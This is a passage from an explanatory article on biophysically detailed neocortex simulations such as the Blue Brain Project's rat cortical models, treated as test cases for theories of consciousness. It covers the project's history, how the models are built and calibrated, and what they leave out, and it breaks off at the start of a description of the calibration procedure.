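# Detailed simulations of the neocortex, such as the Blue Brain Project, as test cases for theories of consciousness

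## What these simulations are and why consciousness theories are applied to them

The neocortex (cortex for short) is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Detailed simulations of it are computer models of pieces of this sheet in which every neuron has a realistic branching shape and its own electrical behaviour. The best-known models come from the Blue Brain Project, which ran from 2005 to 2024 at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland and mainly modelled the brains of rats and mice. Its two main cortical models contain about 31,000 and 4.2 million neurons. Both include only cortical neurons, and the modellers supply signals to replace those from the rest of the brain and the body.

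The Blue Brain Project was meant to study how brain tissue works, but its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, speculated in interviews that consciousness might emerge from such a model. The question is worth asking whether or not one shares his hopes. A theory of consciousness should specify which features of a brain make it conscious. A simulated piece of cortex reproduces some of a brain's features closely and leaves out others, so applying a theory to it is a good way to find out which features the theory depends on.

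### Neurons, layers and columns

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through fine branches called dendrites and sends signals out along a fibre called the axon. Its membrane has a voltage across it and contains proteins called ion channels, which let charged atoms through. Many of these channels open or close as the voltage changes. When enough of them open together, the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the contact points with other neurons. There it usually triggers the release of a chemical that makes a spike in the next cell either more likely (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Most cortical neurons, 75–80% according to Markram (2006), are pyramidal cells, which excite. Most of the others are interneurons, which inhibit.

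Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their equations for the spike in 1952. By the end of that decade, Wilfrid Rall was working out how voltage spreads through dendrites of a given shape, though according to Markram the field objected because it saw no need for such complexity. A biophysically detailed simulation solves equations of both kinds along the branches of each neuron. The alternative that takes less computation is the point neuron, which has no shape and only adds up its inputs.

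Most areas of the cortex have six layers, numbered from the surface inwards, and the whole sheet is roughly 2 mm thick in primates, according to *Columnar connectome*. The layers differ in their cells and their wiring. In sensory areas, layer 4 has cells that specialise in receiving input from the thalamus, while large pyramidal cells in layer 5 send much of the cortex's output to structures below it.

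The structures beneath the cortex are called subcortical. The thalamus, a paired structure near the middle of the brain, relays most sensory signals to the cortex and exchanges signals with nearly all of it. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, regulates breathing and heartbeat and contains groups of cells that keep the cortex awake. Neuromodulators, such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline, are chemicals that change how readily neurons fire and how strongly synapses act. A few small groups of cells, mostly subcortical, release them over wide areas of the brain.

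The term "cortical column" needs more caution than the rest of this vocabulary. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single cells in the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that neurons stacked above one another respond to similar stimuli. He later proposed that the column was an elementary unit of the entire cortex. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how, half a century after the discovery, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and concluded that the column may have no function at all. One problem is anatomical. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* explains that responses shift abruptly about every half-millimetre, yet stained tissue shows no boundary between one column and the next. The minicolumn, a proposed smaller unit, ran into the same problem. In one set of reconstructed cells from cat visual cortex, 90% of the synapses lay more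 than 100 micrometres outside the minicolumn.

Blue Brain's column is best thought of as a core sample of cortex. Markram based its width on the spread of the dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells, which gave a cylinder about 0.5 mm across and 1.5 mm tall. That is a sensible way to choose a volume to model, but it is no reason to think that the volume is a natural unit, let alone one that could have experiences of its own.

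### The Blue Brain Project, 2005–2024

Markram came to EPFL in 2002. The university's president, Patrick Aebischer, wanted it to become strong in both computing and biomedicine. He recalled in Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* that Markram gave EPFL "an excuse to buy a Blue Gene", then a new IBM supercomputer. EPFL and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project on 1 July 2005.

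The date of the first column depends on what counts as one. In February 2006 Markram wrote that a version with 10,000 neurons was already running and needed only refinement. The Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* dates the first model column, which used simplified neurons, to that summer, and the completion of an initial rat column to 26 November 2007. The first full publication appeared eight years later, in the journal *Cell* in October 2015. It had 82 contributing scientists and described a piece of somatosensory cortex (the area for touch and body sense) from a two-week-old rat. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* counts 31,346 neurons of 55 shape types in this "2015 column".

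Its successor, the somatosensory model, covers a much larger stretch of the same cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, according to *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*. The team released it with preprints in 2023. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026), the final account of the model's activity, came out in January 2026, more than a year after the project had closed. In 2023 the project also published a separate model of a small piece of mouse thalamus, with 14,000 neurons.

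Markram's larger forecasts did not come true on schedule. In 2008 he expected a simulation of a complete rat brain within two years, and in 2010 he thought a simulation of a human brain was possible within ten. He conceived and at first led the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with human brain simulation as a central aim. A restructuring in 2016 moved the project towards general research infrastructure. By the early 2020s the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ* stated that nobody had yet begun a project to simulate the human brain.

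The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* lists what the project intended to leave behind: detailed models of most parts of the mouse brain, simplified models of the less familiar parts, and the software to build more. It also notes that the models represent averages over many measurements and are not copies of any particular animal's brain, so none of them could be continuing the memories or experiences of an individual rat.

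The Open Brain Institute, a non-profit founded by Henry and Kamila Markram, took over the project's software and data and opened in March 2025. It gives researchers the project's methods and tools through online "virtual labs", where they can start from existing models. According to Markram in The Innovator's *Henry Markram On Brain-Based AGI*, these models covered parts of the mouse and rat brain and small pieces of the human brain by early 2026. At a neuroscience conference in November 2025, the institute demonstrated live simulation and AI-assisted exploration of its data. It was still adding to the service in mid-2026. Mandge's *Open Brain Institute Webinar # 3* announced a June webinar on tools for inspecting, repairing and comparing neuron shapes. Anyone can now test a claim about cortical activity on the models themselves without working in Markram's laboratory.

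### What Markram said about consciousness

In the founding paper, Markram wrote almost nothing about consciousness. He listed ten things that the simulations might teach us, including what each type of ion channel does, how circuits store memories and where disease strikes. The list includes "the emergence of intelligence" but not consciousness, which he mentioned only in the last sentence of the article, where he hoped the work would lead to new theories.

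In interviews, Markram went further. Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*, a feature for *Seed* magazine, asked him whether a properly built brain model would be self-conscious too. "When I say everything, I mean everything," Markram answered. He described consciousness as a massive exchange of information among brain cells and saw no reason why a precise model of that exchange should not produce a conscious mind. But he was talking about a whole brain, and he planned to put a complete rat model into a robot body because no one would know what it could do until then. Lehrer himself wrote, of the 10,000-neuron column, that the microchips "were turning themselves into a mind".

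Two years later, the press again claimed more than Markram did. *Discover* magazine introduced its February 2010 interview by saying that he was closing in on "a truly conscious machine". In *The Man Who Builds Brains* (Kushner, 2010), Markram said he did not believe the existing model was conscious. He compared the appearance of consciousness to a liquid turning into a gas and said it was very hard to know how much detail the change requires, though he thought the project might reveal how much. In 2012 he told the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (*Did the Universe evolve the “Blue Brain Project” to become aware*) that consciousness is "a consequence" and probably does not guide anything at lower levels of the brain.

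The Blue Brain Project's FAQ, however, says that simulating consciousness "never has been" a goal. That is fair as a description of the research programme, since the milestones concern cells, synapses, software and brain regions, and no experiment on the project's timeline tests for consciousness. But it greatly oversimplifies how the project's director presented the work in 2008. Neither the hopes nor the denial is evidence about the models, and Markram offered no worked-out theory that would tell anyone when a simulation had become conscious.

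### Why a piece of simulated cortex is a useful test

Researchers normally judge whether a person is conscious by asking them or watching what they do, and with animals they can only watch. Neither method works on a simulated column, which has no muscles or language and whose output is a record of voltages and spikes. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG*, for example, simulates a whisker flick by activating a set of virtual thalamic fibres that run into about 210,000 model neurons. The cortical response closely matches recordings from living animals, but the model has no body whose behaviour could be observed. A theory that relies on behaviour or report as evidence can therefore be applied to the simulation only through what it says about the mechanism.

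The way the models were built also makes them useful as test cases. Blue Brain's modellers worked upwards from measured parts, whereas many computational neuroscientists pick a function, such as recognising objects, and engineer a network that performs it. Markram objected that there are always many ways to engineer a function, so success reveals little about how the brain does it. If the column has a property that matters to some theory of consciousness, the modellers did not put it there to satisfy that theory.

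Gamma oscillations are an early example. These are fast rhythms, at 40 to 80 cycles per second in Markram's description, and a famous theory held that they bind separate features into one perception and so form the basis of consciousness. Markram told Kushner that the rhythm appeared in the model one week without anyone having tried to produce it, and in the same answer said he did not think Blue Brain was conscious. Both statements are reasonable, but together they raise a problem for the theory. If the rhythm is sufficient for consciousness, the simulated column was conscious; otherwise, the theory needs a further condition. "The rest of the brain" is too vague a condition without an account of which part is needed and what it contributes.

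Practical considerations, rather than views about consciousness, largely determined what the models leave out. Markram chose the cortex because it is orderly and so easier to model, whereas subcortical neurons, he said, come in "all kinds of shapes". He chose two-week-old rats largely because slices of their brains keep well for a day or two. Several theories place something essential to consciousness in the excluded regions, while others place everything essential in the cortex, so the models give proponents of both views a specific case to disagree about.

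### Two questions, and what makes a candidate subject

It is easy to run together two different doubts about whether such a simulation could be conscious.

One question is whether cortex on its own, with this wiring and this activity, is organised in the way consciousness requires. The same question would arise for a slab of living cortex in a dish, with electrodes supplying its input, so it does not depend on the use of a computer.

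The other question is whether a computer that calculates the behaviour of a piece of biology with the right organisation for consciousness would itself be conscious, or would only describe something that is. This question would remain even if the model included the entire brain and a body.

A cortex-only simulation is conscious only if cortex alone is enough for consciousness and a simulation can stand in for living tissue. Someone can accept one of these conditions and reject the other. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs a brainstem will deny that a cortex-only simulation is conscious, but may still accept a simulated brainstem as good enough. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the causal power that a physical system has over itself. On this theory, living cortex might be conscious while the computer simulating it is not, because what counts in the computer is how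 its chips affect one another. Computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness on any hardware, implies that a simulation can be conscious but leaves open whether cortex alone performs the right computation.

According to the Blue Brain Project's FAQ, how soon a simulation could be conscious depends on how much detail it needs. The FAQ says that a conscious simulation is decades or centuries away if every atomic interaction matters, but that something that looks like consciousness could appear much sooner if the basic interactions between neurons are enough. It then raises a separate issue by adding that simulating consciousness is not the same as consciousness itself. If that is right, no amount of detail would make a simulation conscious, but the FAQ gives no argument for the claim.

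Since nobody can yet settle these matters, a weaker notion than "conscious" is useful. A candidate subject is a system that has a realistic possibility of conscious experience according to at least one serious, evidence-based theory. Most researchers don't have to accept the theory, and the system doesn't have to be probably conscious. But a bare logical possibility is not enough, and neither is a hunch, even from the person who built the system. Resemblance to a brain is also not enough by itself. Some theory has to connect the features the simulation shares with a brain to experience, and that connection has to hold for the simulation as it actually runs, despite what it leaves out.

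## How a piece of cortex is rebuilt in software

How closely a simulated cortex resembles a living one depends on how it was built, and especially on how much its builders had to guess. Nobody had recorded from every neuron or traced every synapse in the volume of rat brain that Blue Brain's modellers wanted to simulate, so they collected samples (about a thousand neuron shapes, electrical recordings from a few thousand cells, measurements of a few dozen kinds of connection) and wrote algorithms to fill in the rest. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) describes the method for the 2015 column. The somatosensory model follows the same steps with newer data and several corrections.

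### Placing the neurons

The modellers first needed to know how many neurons to include. Published densities for this kind of tissue ranged from 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, and even the highest was too low to account for the number of synapses. So the team stained tissue from six rats and counted the neurons. They found about 108,700 per cubic millimetre, which gives roughly 31,000 neurons for the column's 0.29 cubic millimetres. Of these, 87% were excitatory and 13% inhibitory.

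The column has flat, parallel layers, whereas the somatosensory model follows the real curve of the brain. The curve comes from an atlas, a three-dimensional map that assigns each small cube of tissue to a brain region. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* describes how the team started with an atlas of the adult rat and shrank it by about 3% to fit a two-week-old rat. They then gave each cube a depth, a direction towards the brain's surface and a density for every type of neuron. Curvature has a large effect on which layers a neuron's inputs come from. Where the cortex bulges outwards, neurons in the model get almost twice as many inputs from layer 3 as from layer 6, and where it folds inwards the ratio is nearly reversed.

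The neuron shapes came mostly from slices of rat brain. For the 2015 column, the team recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons. Only 2,052 took the stain well enough for an expert to classify them, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. Slicing cuts off branches, so an algorithm regrew the missing ends. For more variety, the modellers made copies of each tracing with slightly altered branch angles and lengths. The 4.2 million neurons in the somatosensory model are copies and variants of 1,017 tracings, 896 of them from the old collection. Some combine the axon of one traced cell with the dendrites of another of the same type.

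Another algorithm places each cell. It chooses a position, then scores the available shapes by whether their parts would land in the right layers. For instance, a tall layer 5 pyramidal cell placed near the top of its layer would extend past the surface of the brain. The algorithm picks a shape at random from the best-scoring tenth, points the cell towards the surface and rotates it by a random angle around that axis. As a check, the team measured how much of the finished volume the branches fill. Dendrites take up 23–47% of the space at different depths, close to the 26–46% found in real tissue. Axons take up only 2–11%, compared with 17–24% in real tissue. The team attributes this gap to the absence of axons that would arrive from brain areas outside the model.

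### The membrane equation

So far the model is only a sculpture. To make it behave electrically, the software divides each neuron into short cylinders called compartments, each small enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout. A simple version of the equation for one compartment, with the two channels that Hodgkin and Huxley described, is:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_L(V-E_L) - \bar g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) - \bar g_K\,n^4(V-E_K) - g_{syn}(t)(V-E_{syn}) + \sum_k g_k(V_k-V)$$

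$V$ is the voltage across the membrane, and $C$, the capacitance, is the charge needed to change that voltage by one unit. The equation tracks how the voltage rises as charge flows in and falls as charge flows out.

Each current through the membrane is a conductance (how easily charge gets through) multiplied by the difference between $V$ and a reversal potential $E$, the voltage at which that current would stop. The leak conductance, $g_L$, comes from channels that are always open, and the leak current pulls the voltage back towards rest. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage, while potassium flows out and lowers it. For these two, $\bar g$ is the conductance with every channel open, and the letters after it give the fraction open now. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured a sodium channel with three gates that open as the voltage rises ($m$) and one that closes more slowly ($h$), and a potassium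 channel with four identical gates ($n$). The synaptic term switches on when another neuron's signal arrives. The last term adds the current from each neighbouring compartment, which lets signals spread along a branch and makes the result depend on the neuron's shape.

Each gate variable also needs an equation. For $m$ it is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{m_\infty(V)-m}{\tau_m(V)}$$

In words, $m$ drifts towards a target value $m_\infty$ at a speed set by the time constant $\tau_m$, and both depend on the voltage.

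The computer solves these equations in small time steps. NEURON, the simulation program that Blue Brain extended to run on supercomputers, uses steps of 0.025 milliseconds by default. Suppose a compartment has a capacitance of 100 picofarads (pF) and a voltage of −60 millivolts (mV). Apart from the time step, the numbers here are round ones chosen for illustration. Conductances are in nanosiemens (nS) and currents in picoamperes (pA).

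| Current | Open conductance | Voltage difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5 nS | −60 − (−70) = 10 mV | 50 pA out |
| Sodium | 4,000 × 0.1³ × 0.5 = 2 nS | −60 − 50 = −110 mV | 220 pA in |
| Potassium | 1,000 × 0.2⁴ = 1.6 nS | −60 − (−90) = 30 mV | 48 pA out |
| Excitatory synapse | 1 nS | −60 − 0 = −60 mV | 60 pA in |
| Neighbour at −58 mV | 20 nS | −58 − (−60) = 2 mV | 40 pA in |

In total, 320 pA flows in and 98 pA flows out, for a net inward current of 222 pA. Dividing by the capacitance of 100 pF gives a rise of 2.22 mV per millisecond, or about 0.056 mV in one step, so the new voltage is −59.944 mV.

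The simulation then updates the gates. Suppose that at this voltage $m$ has a target of 0.14 and a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds. In one step it goes from 0.10 to 0.11. Because the equation cubes $m$, this small change raises the sodium conductance from 2 to about 2.7 nS. In the next step more sodium flows in, the voltage rises faster and more gates open, in a runaway process that starts a spike.

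A second of simulated activity takes 40,000 such steps for every compartment of every neuron. The real program uses a more stable method that solves for all of a neuron's compartments together, and the 2015 column has 13 classes of ion channel rather than two, but the calculation is the same kind. The voltages are numbers that the program updates in this way, and anyone applying a theory of consciousness to the simulation would have to interpret them.

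### Fitting the channels to recordings

Nobody can count every ion channel on every branch of a neuron, so modellers use recordings of how real cells respond when an electrode injects current. They search for channel densities that make the model cell respond in the same way.

The team applied a standard set of current pulses to more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 electrical types, including steady firing, slowing and stuttering. They extracted features from the recordings, such as the height and width of a spike, the gaps between spikes and the resistance of the cell at rest. An evolutionary algorithm then tried many sets of channel densities, with separate values for the cell body, the dendrites and the start of the axon. It scored each set by how many standard deviations the resulting features lay from the experimental average, kept the best sets, varied them and tested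 the new versions.

A parameter set that works for one neuron's shape may fail in other neurons of the same type, so each new combination has to pass a test. For the 2015 column, Markram and colleagues tested the candidates with pulses not used in the fitting and kept about 40% of them, which left 121,231 distinct neuron models. For the somatosensory model, Isbister and colleagues report fits that carry over to new shapes five times as well, but they give the test's cut-off as two standard deviations in their results section and five in their methods section.

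The fit is best at the cell body, where most of the recordings come from. In the 2015 column, signals travelling along the long upper dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells shrank to about a third of their size over 174 micrometres, compared with 273 in published measurements. Those measurements came from adult rats, whose dendrites are thicker, and the discrepancy disappeared in model cells with dendrites of adult width. The newer neuron models match the published dendritic data better. The models are good evidence of how a given type of neuron behaves, but weaker evidence of which ion channels produce that behaviour. Even a perfect match would not show that the channels are right, because quite different mixtures of channels can produce nearly the same voltage trace.

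### From near-touches to synapses

Once every neuron is in place, the software finds appositions, the points where an axon passes close enough to another cell to form a synapse. The 2015 column has about 638 million of them. If every apposition became a synapse, the wiring would be badly wrong. For example, one inhibitory cell that the team examined would have connected to almost every pyramidal cell nearby. The algorithm therefore removes most appositions in stages.

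The pruning algorithm first deletes appositions, the points where an axon passes close enough to another neuron to form a synapse, at random. It then removes the remaining contacts between pairs of neurons that have too few, because real cortical neurons usually connect through several synapses or not at all. Finally, it removes whole connections at random until the spacing of synapses along each axon matches measurements. About 36.7 million synapses remain, or one apposition in seventeen. A neuron in the column connects to 255 others on average, with four or five synapses per connection.

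In the model, the probability that two types of neuron connect results from the neurons' shapes and the pruning rules. Because the modellers didn't set this probability themselves, they can compare it with experiments. But experimental results vary widely. For connections from excitatory cells in layers 2 and 3 to one class of inhibitory cell, published probabilities range from zero to 88%.

The column's own neurons supply only about a fifth of the synapses that its dendrites have room for. Markram and colleagues estimated that axons from outside the column would form another 147 million, for a total of 184 million. This is close to the 182 million found in a separate electron microscope count of a comparable volume of real cortex, though their estimate depends on an assumed density of 1.1 synapses per micrometre of dendrite. The modellers have to compensate for the missing four-fifths.

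The somatosensory model includes some connections that the column lacked. Tracings from slices are reliable only within about a millimetre of the cell body, so a different algorithm creates the longer, "mid-range" connections. This algorithm uses tracing experiments in mice, which show how strongly each region connects to the others, which layers the axons reach and which part of one region corresponds to which part of another. Each mid-range synapse has a source neuron and a place on a dendrite, but the model contains no axon joining the two.

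The team searched the resulting network for groups of neurons that can be ordered so that each neuron connects to all the later ones. Local wiring alone contains such groups of up to eight neurons, and local and mid-range wiring together contain groups of up to 19. Random networks with the same numbers of connections per cell, or with the same dependence of connection probability on distance, had far fewer of the large groups. Layer 5 neurons act as hubs that provide shortcuts between distant cells. These features follow from the pruning rules and the mouse data rather than from deliberate design, and they are only as reliable as those sources.

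### How a model synapse releases its vesicles

A synapse stores its chemical transmitter in small packets called vesicles. Whether a spike releases any of them depends partly on chance and partly on the last few spikes, which may have left the synapse short of vesicles (depression) or made release more likely (facilitation). Both effects last from tens of milliseconds to a second or so.

Blue Brain uses the Tsodyks–Markram model, which Markram helped to develop in the 1990s. It needs three main numbers: $U$, the probability that a vesicle is released after a long rest; $D$, the time constant for refilling the store; and $F$, the time constant for the decay of facilitation. Let $u_n$ be the release probability at the $n$th spike and $R_n$ the fraction of the store that is full. After a gap of $\Delta t$, the values at the next spike are

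$$u_{n+1} = U + u_n(1-U)e^{-\Delta t/F}$$

$$R_{n+1} = 1 - \left[1 - R_n(1-u_n)\right]e^{-\Delta t/D}$$

and the average release at each spike is $u_nR_n$.

In the 2015 column, when a pyramidal cell fires twice in quick succession, the second spike has a weaker effect than the first on other pyramidal cells but a stronger one on Martinotti cells, a type of inhibitory neuron. Synapses between pyramidal cells have $U = 0.5$, $D = 671$ ms and $F = 17$ ms. The first spike releases half the store. After 50 ms the store is only 54% full, so a second spike then releases about 0.28 of a full store, a little over half as much as the first. Synapses from pyramidal cells onto Martinotti cells have $U = 0.09$, $D = 138$ ms and $F = 670$ ms. With the same 50 ms gap, the second spike releases about 0.16, roughly 70% more than the first.

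These are averages. In the stochastic version, the synapse has a small number of vesicles ready for release. At each spike, the program randomly determines whether each one is released. The time each empty place takes to refill is also random. The receiving cell's response therefore varies from trial to trial, as it does in real tissue. Occasionally a single vesicle is released without a spike. The release probability also depends on the calcium concentration outside the cells, which the modellers can set for the whole network. This concentration is lower in a living brain than in the fluid that usually surrounds a slice.

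After a vesicle opens, a conductance in the receiving compartment ($g_{syn}$ in the membrane equation) rises quickly and falls more slowly. Excitatory synapses have a fast component (AMPA) and a slower one (NMDA), which passes little current unless the membrane's voltage is already raised. Inhibitory synapses use GABA.

Most synapse strengths in the 2015 column are estimates, because experimenters had measured only a small fraction of its 1,941 possible pairings of neuron types. When the team put published conductances into the model, the responses at the cell body were too small. The team concluded that the usual recording method underestimates conductances, and raised them about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones. It then applied averages for broad classes of connection to the pairings without data. On ten connections not used in the adjustment, the model's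 response sizes correlated with the measured ones at $r = 0.6$.

Isbister and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 across 27 connections for the somatosensory model. They had adjusted the connection strengths until simulated pairs of cells matched recordings, and because such recordings are scarce, they checked the result against the same data. The 0.99 therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but the 0.6 is a better guide to how far one can trust the strengths that nobody has measured.

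The modellers follow a rule that once they have set a value at one level, they do not change it later to make the whole network behave better. For example, if a synapse matches recordings from pairs of cells, it keeps its strength whatever the network then does. According to Isbister and colleagues, this leaves only ten free parameters for the whole network, all of which concern the extrinsic input. The modellers made at least one exception, choosing a larger value for one connection from the thalamus to layer 5 after seeing the firing rates that resulted. Still, the rule supports the idea that the network's behaviour results mostly from its parts.

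### The two models side by side

| | 2015 column | Somatosensory model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 31,000 | 4.2 million |
| Tissue | 0.29 mm³ of the hindlimb area | eight subregions |
| Synapses between modelled neurons | about 37 million | 9.1 billion local, 4.1 billion mid-range |
| Traced neuron shapes | 1,009 | 1,017 |
| Shape types | 55 | 60 |
| Electrical types | 11 | 11 |
| Kinds of thalamic fibre | 1 | 2 |

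The total of 14.2 billion synapses in the anatomy paper also includes about a billion from thalamic fibres. In one passage, Isbister and colleagues give the local and mid-range counts as 9,138 billion and 4,075 billion, a misprint for millions. The printed figures would give each neuron some three million synapses, whereas the true counts give about 3,100.

The somatosensory model is about 140 times larger than the column, mostly because it covers more area. It has nearly the same range of neuron shapes and the same number of electrical types. Unlike the column, it includes several regions that send signals to one another, which matters for theories of consciousness that involve communication between distant parts of the cortex.

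### Measured, inferred and borrowed

Both models are supposed to represent a two-week-old rat. For the column, the cell counts, most of the cell shapes and the electrical recordings come from rats of that age and from the part of the cortex being modeled. The larger model needed data that nobody had for rats that young, so the team used an atlas from adult rats, as well as data from mice and from other regions.

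The strengths and targets of the mid-range connections are based on data from mice, as are the reach and length of the thalamic axons. The layers where those axons form synapses are based on data from the barrel cortex, the whisker area, which the model leaves out. The anatomy paper acknowledges that some of this evidence is thin. The team had only one suitable traced neuron, from a mouse, for fibres from the posterior medial nucleus, a part of the thalamus thought to carry higher-order information. That neuron's axon mostly avoided the somatosensory cortex, so the team used its spread in the motor cortex instead. The team had no measurements of the electrical strength of these synapses, so it reused values from another thalamic pathway.

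Isbister and colleagues reply that other modellers also mix data sources, citing a review in which all 19 data-driven models of rodent cortical circuits did so in some way. That is a fair defence of the model as a research tool, since rats and mice share many mechanisms. It gives less support for treating the simulation as a copy of a possible brain, because a property that depends on a fine balance between the parts might not survive the mixing.

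### The mismatch with electron microscopy

With an electron microscope, researchers can see individual synapses and trace each axon to its targets, so they can test the model's wiring directly. The team compared the somatosensory model with MICrONS, a large reconstruction of mouse visual cortex. Earlier researchers had studied the 163 inhibitory neurons in one part of that dataset and identified which cells each neuron targets and where on those cells its synapses lie. A similar volume of the model has 173 inhibitory neurons.

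The model correctly placed the synapses of one large class of inhibitory cells, those that contain the protein somatostatin. Their axons climb to the upper layers and branch there, which alone explains why they mostly contact the outer parts of dendrites. The model got three other groups wrong. Real basket cells concentrate their synapses on and around their targets' cell bodies, but the simulated ones did not. Cells that contain the peptide VIP mostly inhibit other inhibitory cells, but in the model they contacted whatever was nearby. A third group, which includes the cells of layer 1, tends to make a single synapse with each target, but the model gave it several. The team found no sign that excitatory neurons need extra rules to correct errors like these.

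The modellers then built a rewired version in which the algorithm deletes some appositions before the ordinary pruning begins. For basket cells, it deletes 97% of the appositions that lie away from the cell body. For the VIP group, it deletes 96.5% of the appositions on excitatory cells. This reproduces the pattern in the mouse data. The percentages indicate how selective these cells must be, but how growing axons become so selective is left unexplained.

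Changing the wiring meant readjusting the extrinsic input and retuning the synapses to keep each connection at its measured strength. The two versions behave somewhat differently, mainly in how much inhibition the inhibitory cells receive and in how the layers respond to a stimulus. Researchers can download both, but the original remains the standard model because the mouse data conflict with some of the rat data, for example on how many synapses make up a connection.

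The choice between the two versions may hardly matter for theories of consciousness that depend only on the general layout of excitatory connections. But integrated information theory depends on exactly which elements affect which others, so it could in principle give different results for the two versions, even though both count as models of the same tissue.

### What the models leave out

Both models leave out some parts of the cortex itself. Neither includes glia, the non-neuronal cells whose functions include supplying neurons with energy and clearing away used neurotransmitter. The somatosensory model also lacks gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neighbouring cells. These links are common among certain inhibitory neurons and help them fire together.

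In the model, all pyramidal cells share one electrical type, whatever their shape. This had some empirical basis in the 2015 column, since the team saw no significant bursting in excitatory cells from rats of that age. But researchers have distinguished ten types of pyramidal cell by their electrical behaviour and shape in adult mouse visual cortex. Isbister and colleagues say they know of no way to reproduce such differences with generic ion channels without changing how the channels themselves work, which they don't do because they keep those parameters fixed. The other ten electrical types all belong to inhibitory cells, which are a minority of the model's neurons. This lack of electrical variety among pyramidal cells makes the model a weaker test of theories that give a special role to one kind of them.

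The synapses in the standard simulations change over fractions of a second but do not learn. Follow-up work has added lasting changes in strength.

A Blue Brain team began to add glia in *A multiscale electro-metabolic model of a rat neocortical circuit reveals the impact of ageing on central cortical layers* (2025). The model links the electrical activity of each neuron to equations for energy use and supply in the neuron, in astrocytes (a type of glial cell) and in the blood vessels. Spikes therefore use energy, and a cell that runs short has trouble maintaining its resting voltage. When the team simulated an ageing metabolism, the middle layers of the cortex were affected most. The model treats astrocytes mainly as suppliers of energy, so it still leaves out any part they may play in signalling.

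## What stands in for the missing thalamus, brainstem and senses

Isbister and colleagues report that the first simulations of the somatosensory model produced no activity. The neurons had working channels and synapses, but a cortical neuron spikes mainly because other neurons excite it, and most of the neurons that would normally do so were not in the model. The team estimated that neurons in the full model have about a third of their natural input synapses. In the seven-column patch of about 210,000 neurons where the team did most of its tuning, they have about an eighth, because the patch also lacks connections from other regions and the tissue around its edges.

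All the activity that these models produce therefore depends on extrinsic input, the signals that modellers supply in place of the missing connections.

### A noisy conductance at every cell body

In a living brain, a cortical neuron receives a stream of small excitatory signals from distant regions. The modellers replace the sum of these signals with one fluctuating conductance at the cell body, which lets current in as an excitatory synapse would. The conductance follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard description of a quantity that random kicks push about while a steady pull brings it back to its average:

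$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g(t)-g_0}{\tau} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{\tau}}\;\chi(t)$$

Here $g$ is the injected conductance, $g_0$ its average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The time constant $\tau$ sets how long the effect of a random change in $g$ lasts, and $\chi$ is white noise, a random signal whose value at each moment is independent of its earlier values.

The same conductance would overwhelm a small neuron and hardly affect a large one. The team therefore expressed $g_0$ and $\sigma$ as percentages of each model cell's input conductance at rest, which measures how much current it takes to shift the cell's voltage.

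Suppose that a cell has an input conductance of 10 nS, rests at −75 mV and spikes at about −55 mV. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Let the average injection be 20% of the input conductance, or 2 nS, and let $\sigma$ be 40% of that average, or 0.8 nS. The reversal potential of the injected current is 0 mV, so the voltage settles near

$$V = \frac{10 \times (-75) + 2 \times 0}{10 + 2} = -62.5\ \text{mV}$$

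On average the cell sits 7.5 mV below its threshold of −55 mV. To reach threshold, the conductance would have to rise to about 3.6 nS, which is two standard deviations above its average. The conductance is above that level about 2% of the time, so the cell spikes occasionally and irregularly. If $\sigma$ were only 20% of the average, 3.6 nS would be four standard deviations above the average, and the conductance would exceed it about 0.002% of the time. The cell would then be almost silent unless the modellers raised the average. This calculation leaves out the voltage-dependent channels and input from neighbouring cells, but it shows why both the mean and the noise matter.

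The random part dominates over short times. If $\tau$ is 2.5 milliseconds and the conductance has risen to 3 nS, the pull towards the average lowers it by 0.01 nS in one step of 0.025 milliseconds, while the random change in that step is typically about 0.11 nS in either direction. The pull has a clear effect only over several milliseconds.

The team injects independent noise into each neuron. This noise is purely excitatory because the team judged that the model's own interneurons supply enough inhibition.

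The 2015 column had a cruder substitute, which Ramaswamy, Colangelo and Markram (2018) describe in *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits* as a constant depolarising current into every cell body and random releases of transmitter at every synapse. The modellers raised the release rate at excitatory synapses, layer by layer, to make up for the missing inputs.

### Ten numbers and a calibration loop

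When every neuron in the newer model received the same percentage, some populations became very active while others stayed silent, or the whole network fired in bursts. The team therefore set the average injection separately for nine populations: the inhibitory cells of layer 1, and the excitatory and inhibitory cells of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. The tenth free parameter, shared by all neurons, is the ratio of $\sigma$ to $g_0$.

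The targets were firing rates that other researchers had recorded from the whisker area of anaesthetised rats. Those recordings did not cover the inhibitory cells of layers 1 and 6, so the modellers used the average rate for inhibitory cells in the other layers. Electrodes placed outside the cells mostly pick up large, active neurons, so they overestimate the average rate by an uncertain amount. The modellers therefore kept the recorded ratios between populations but aimed for ten overall levels, from 10% to 100% of the recorded rates.

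The calibration works like this:

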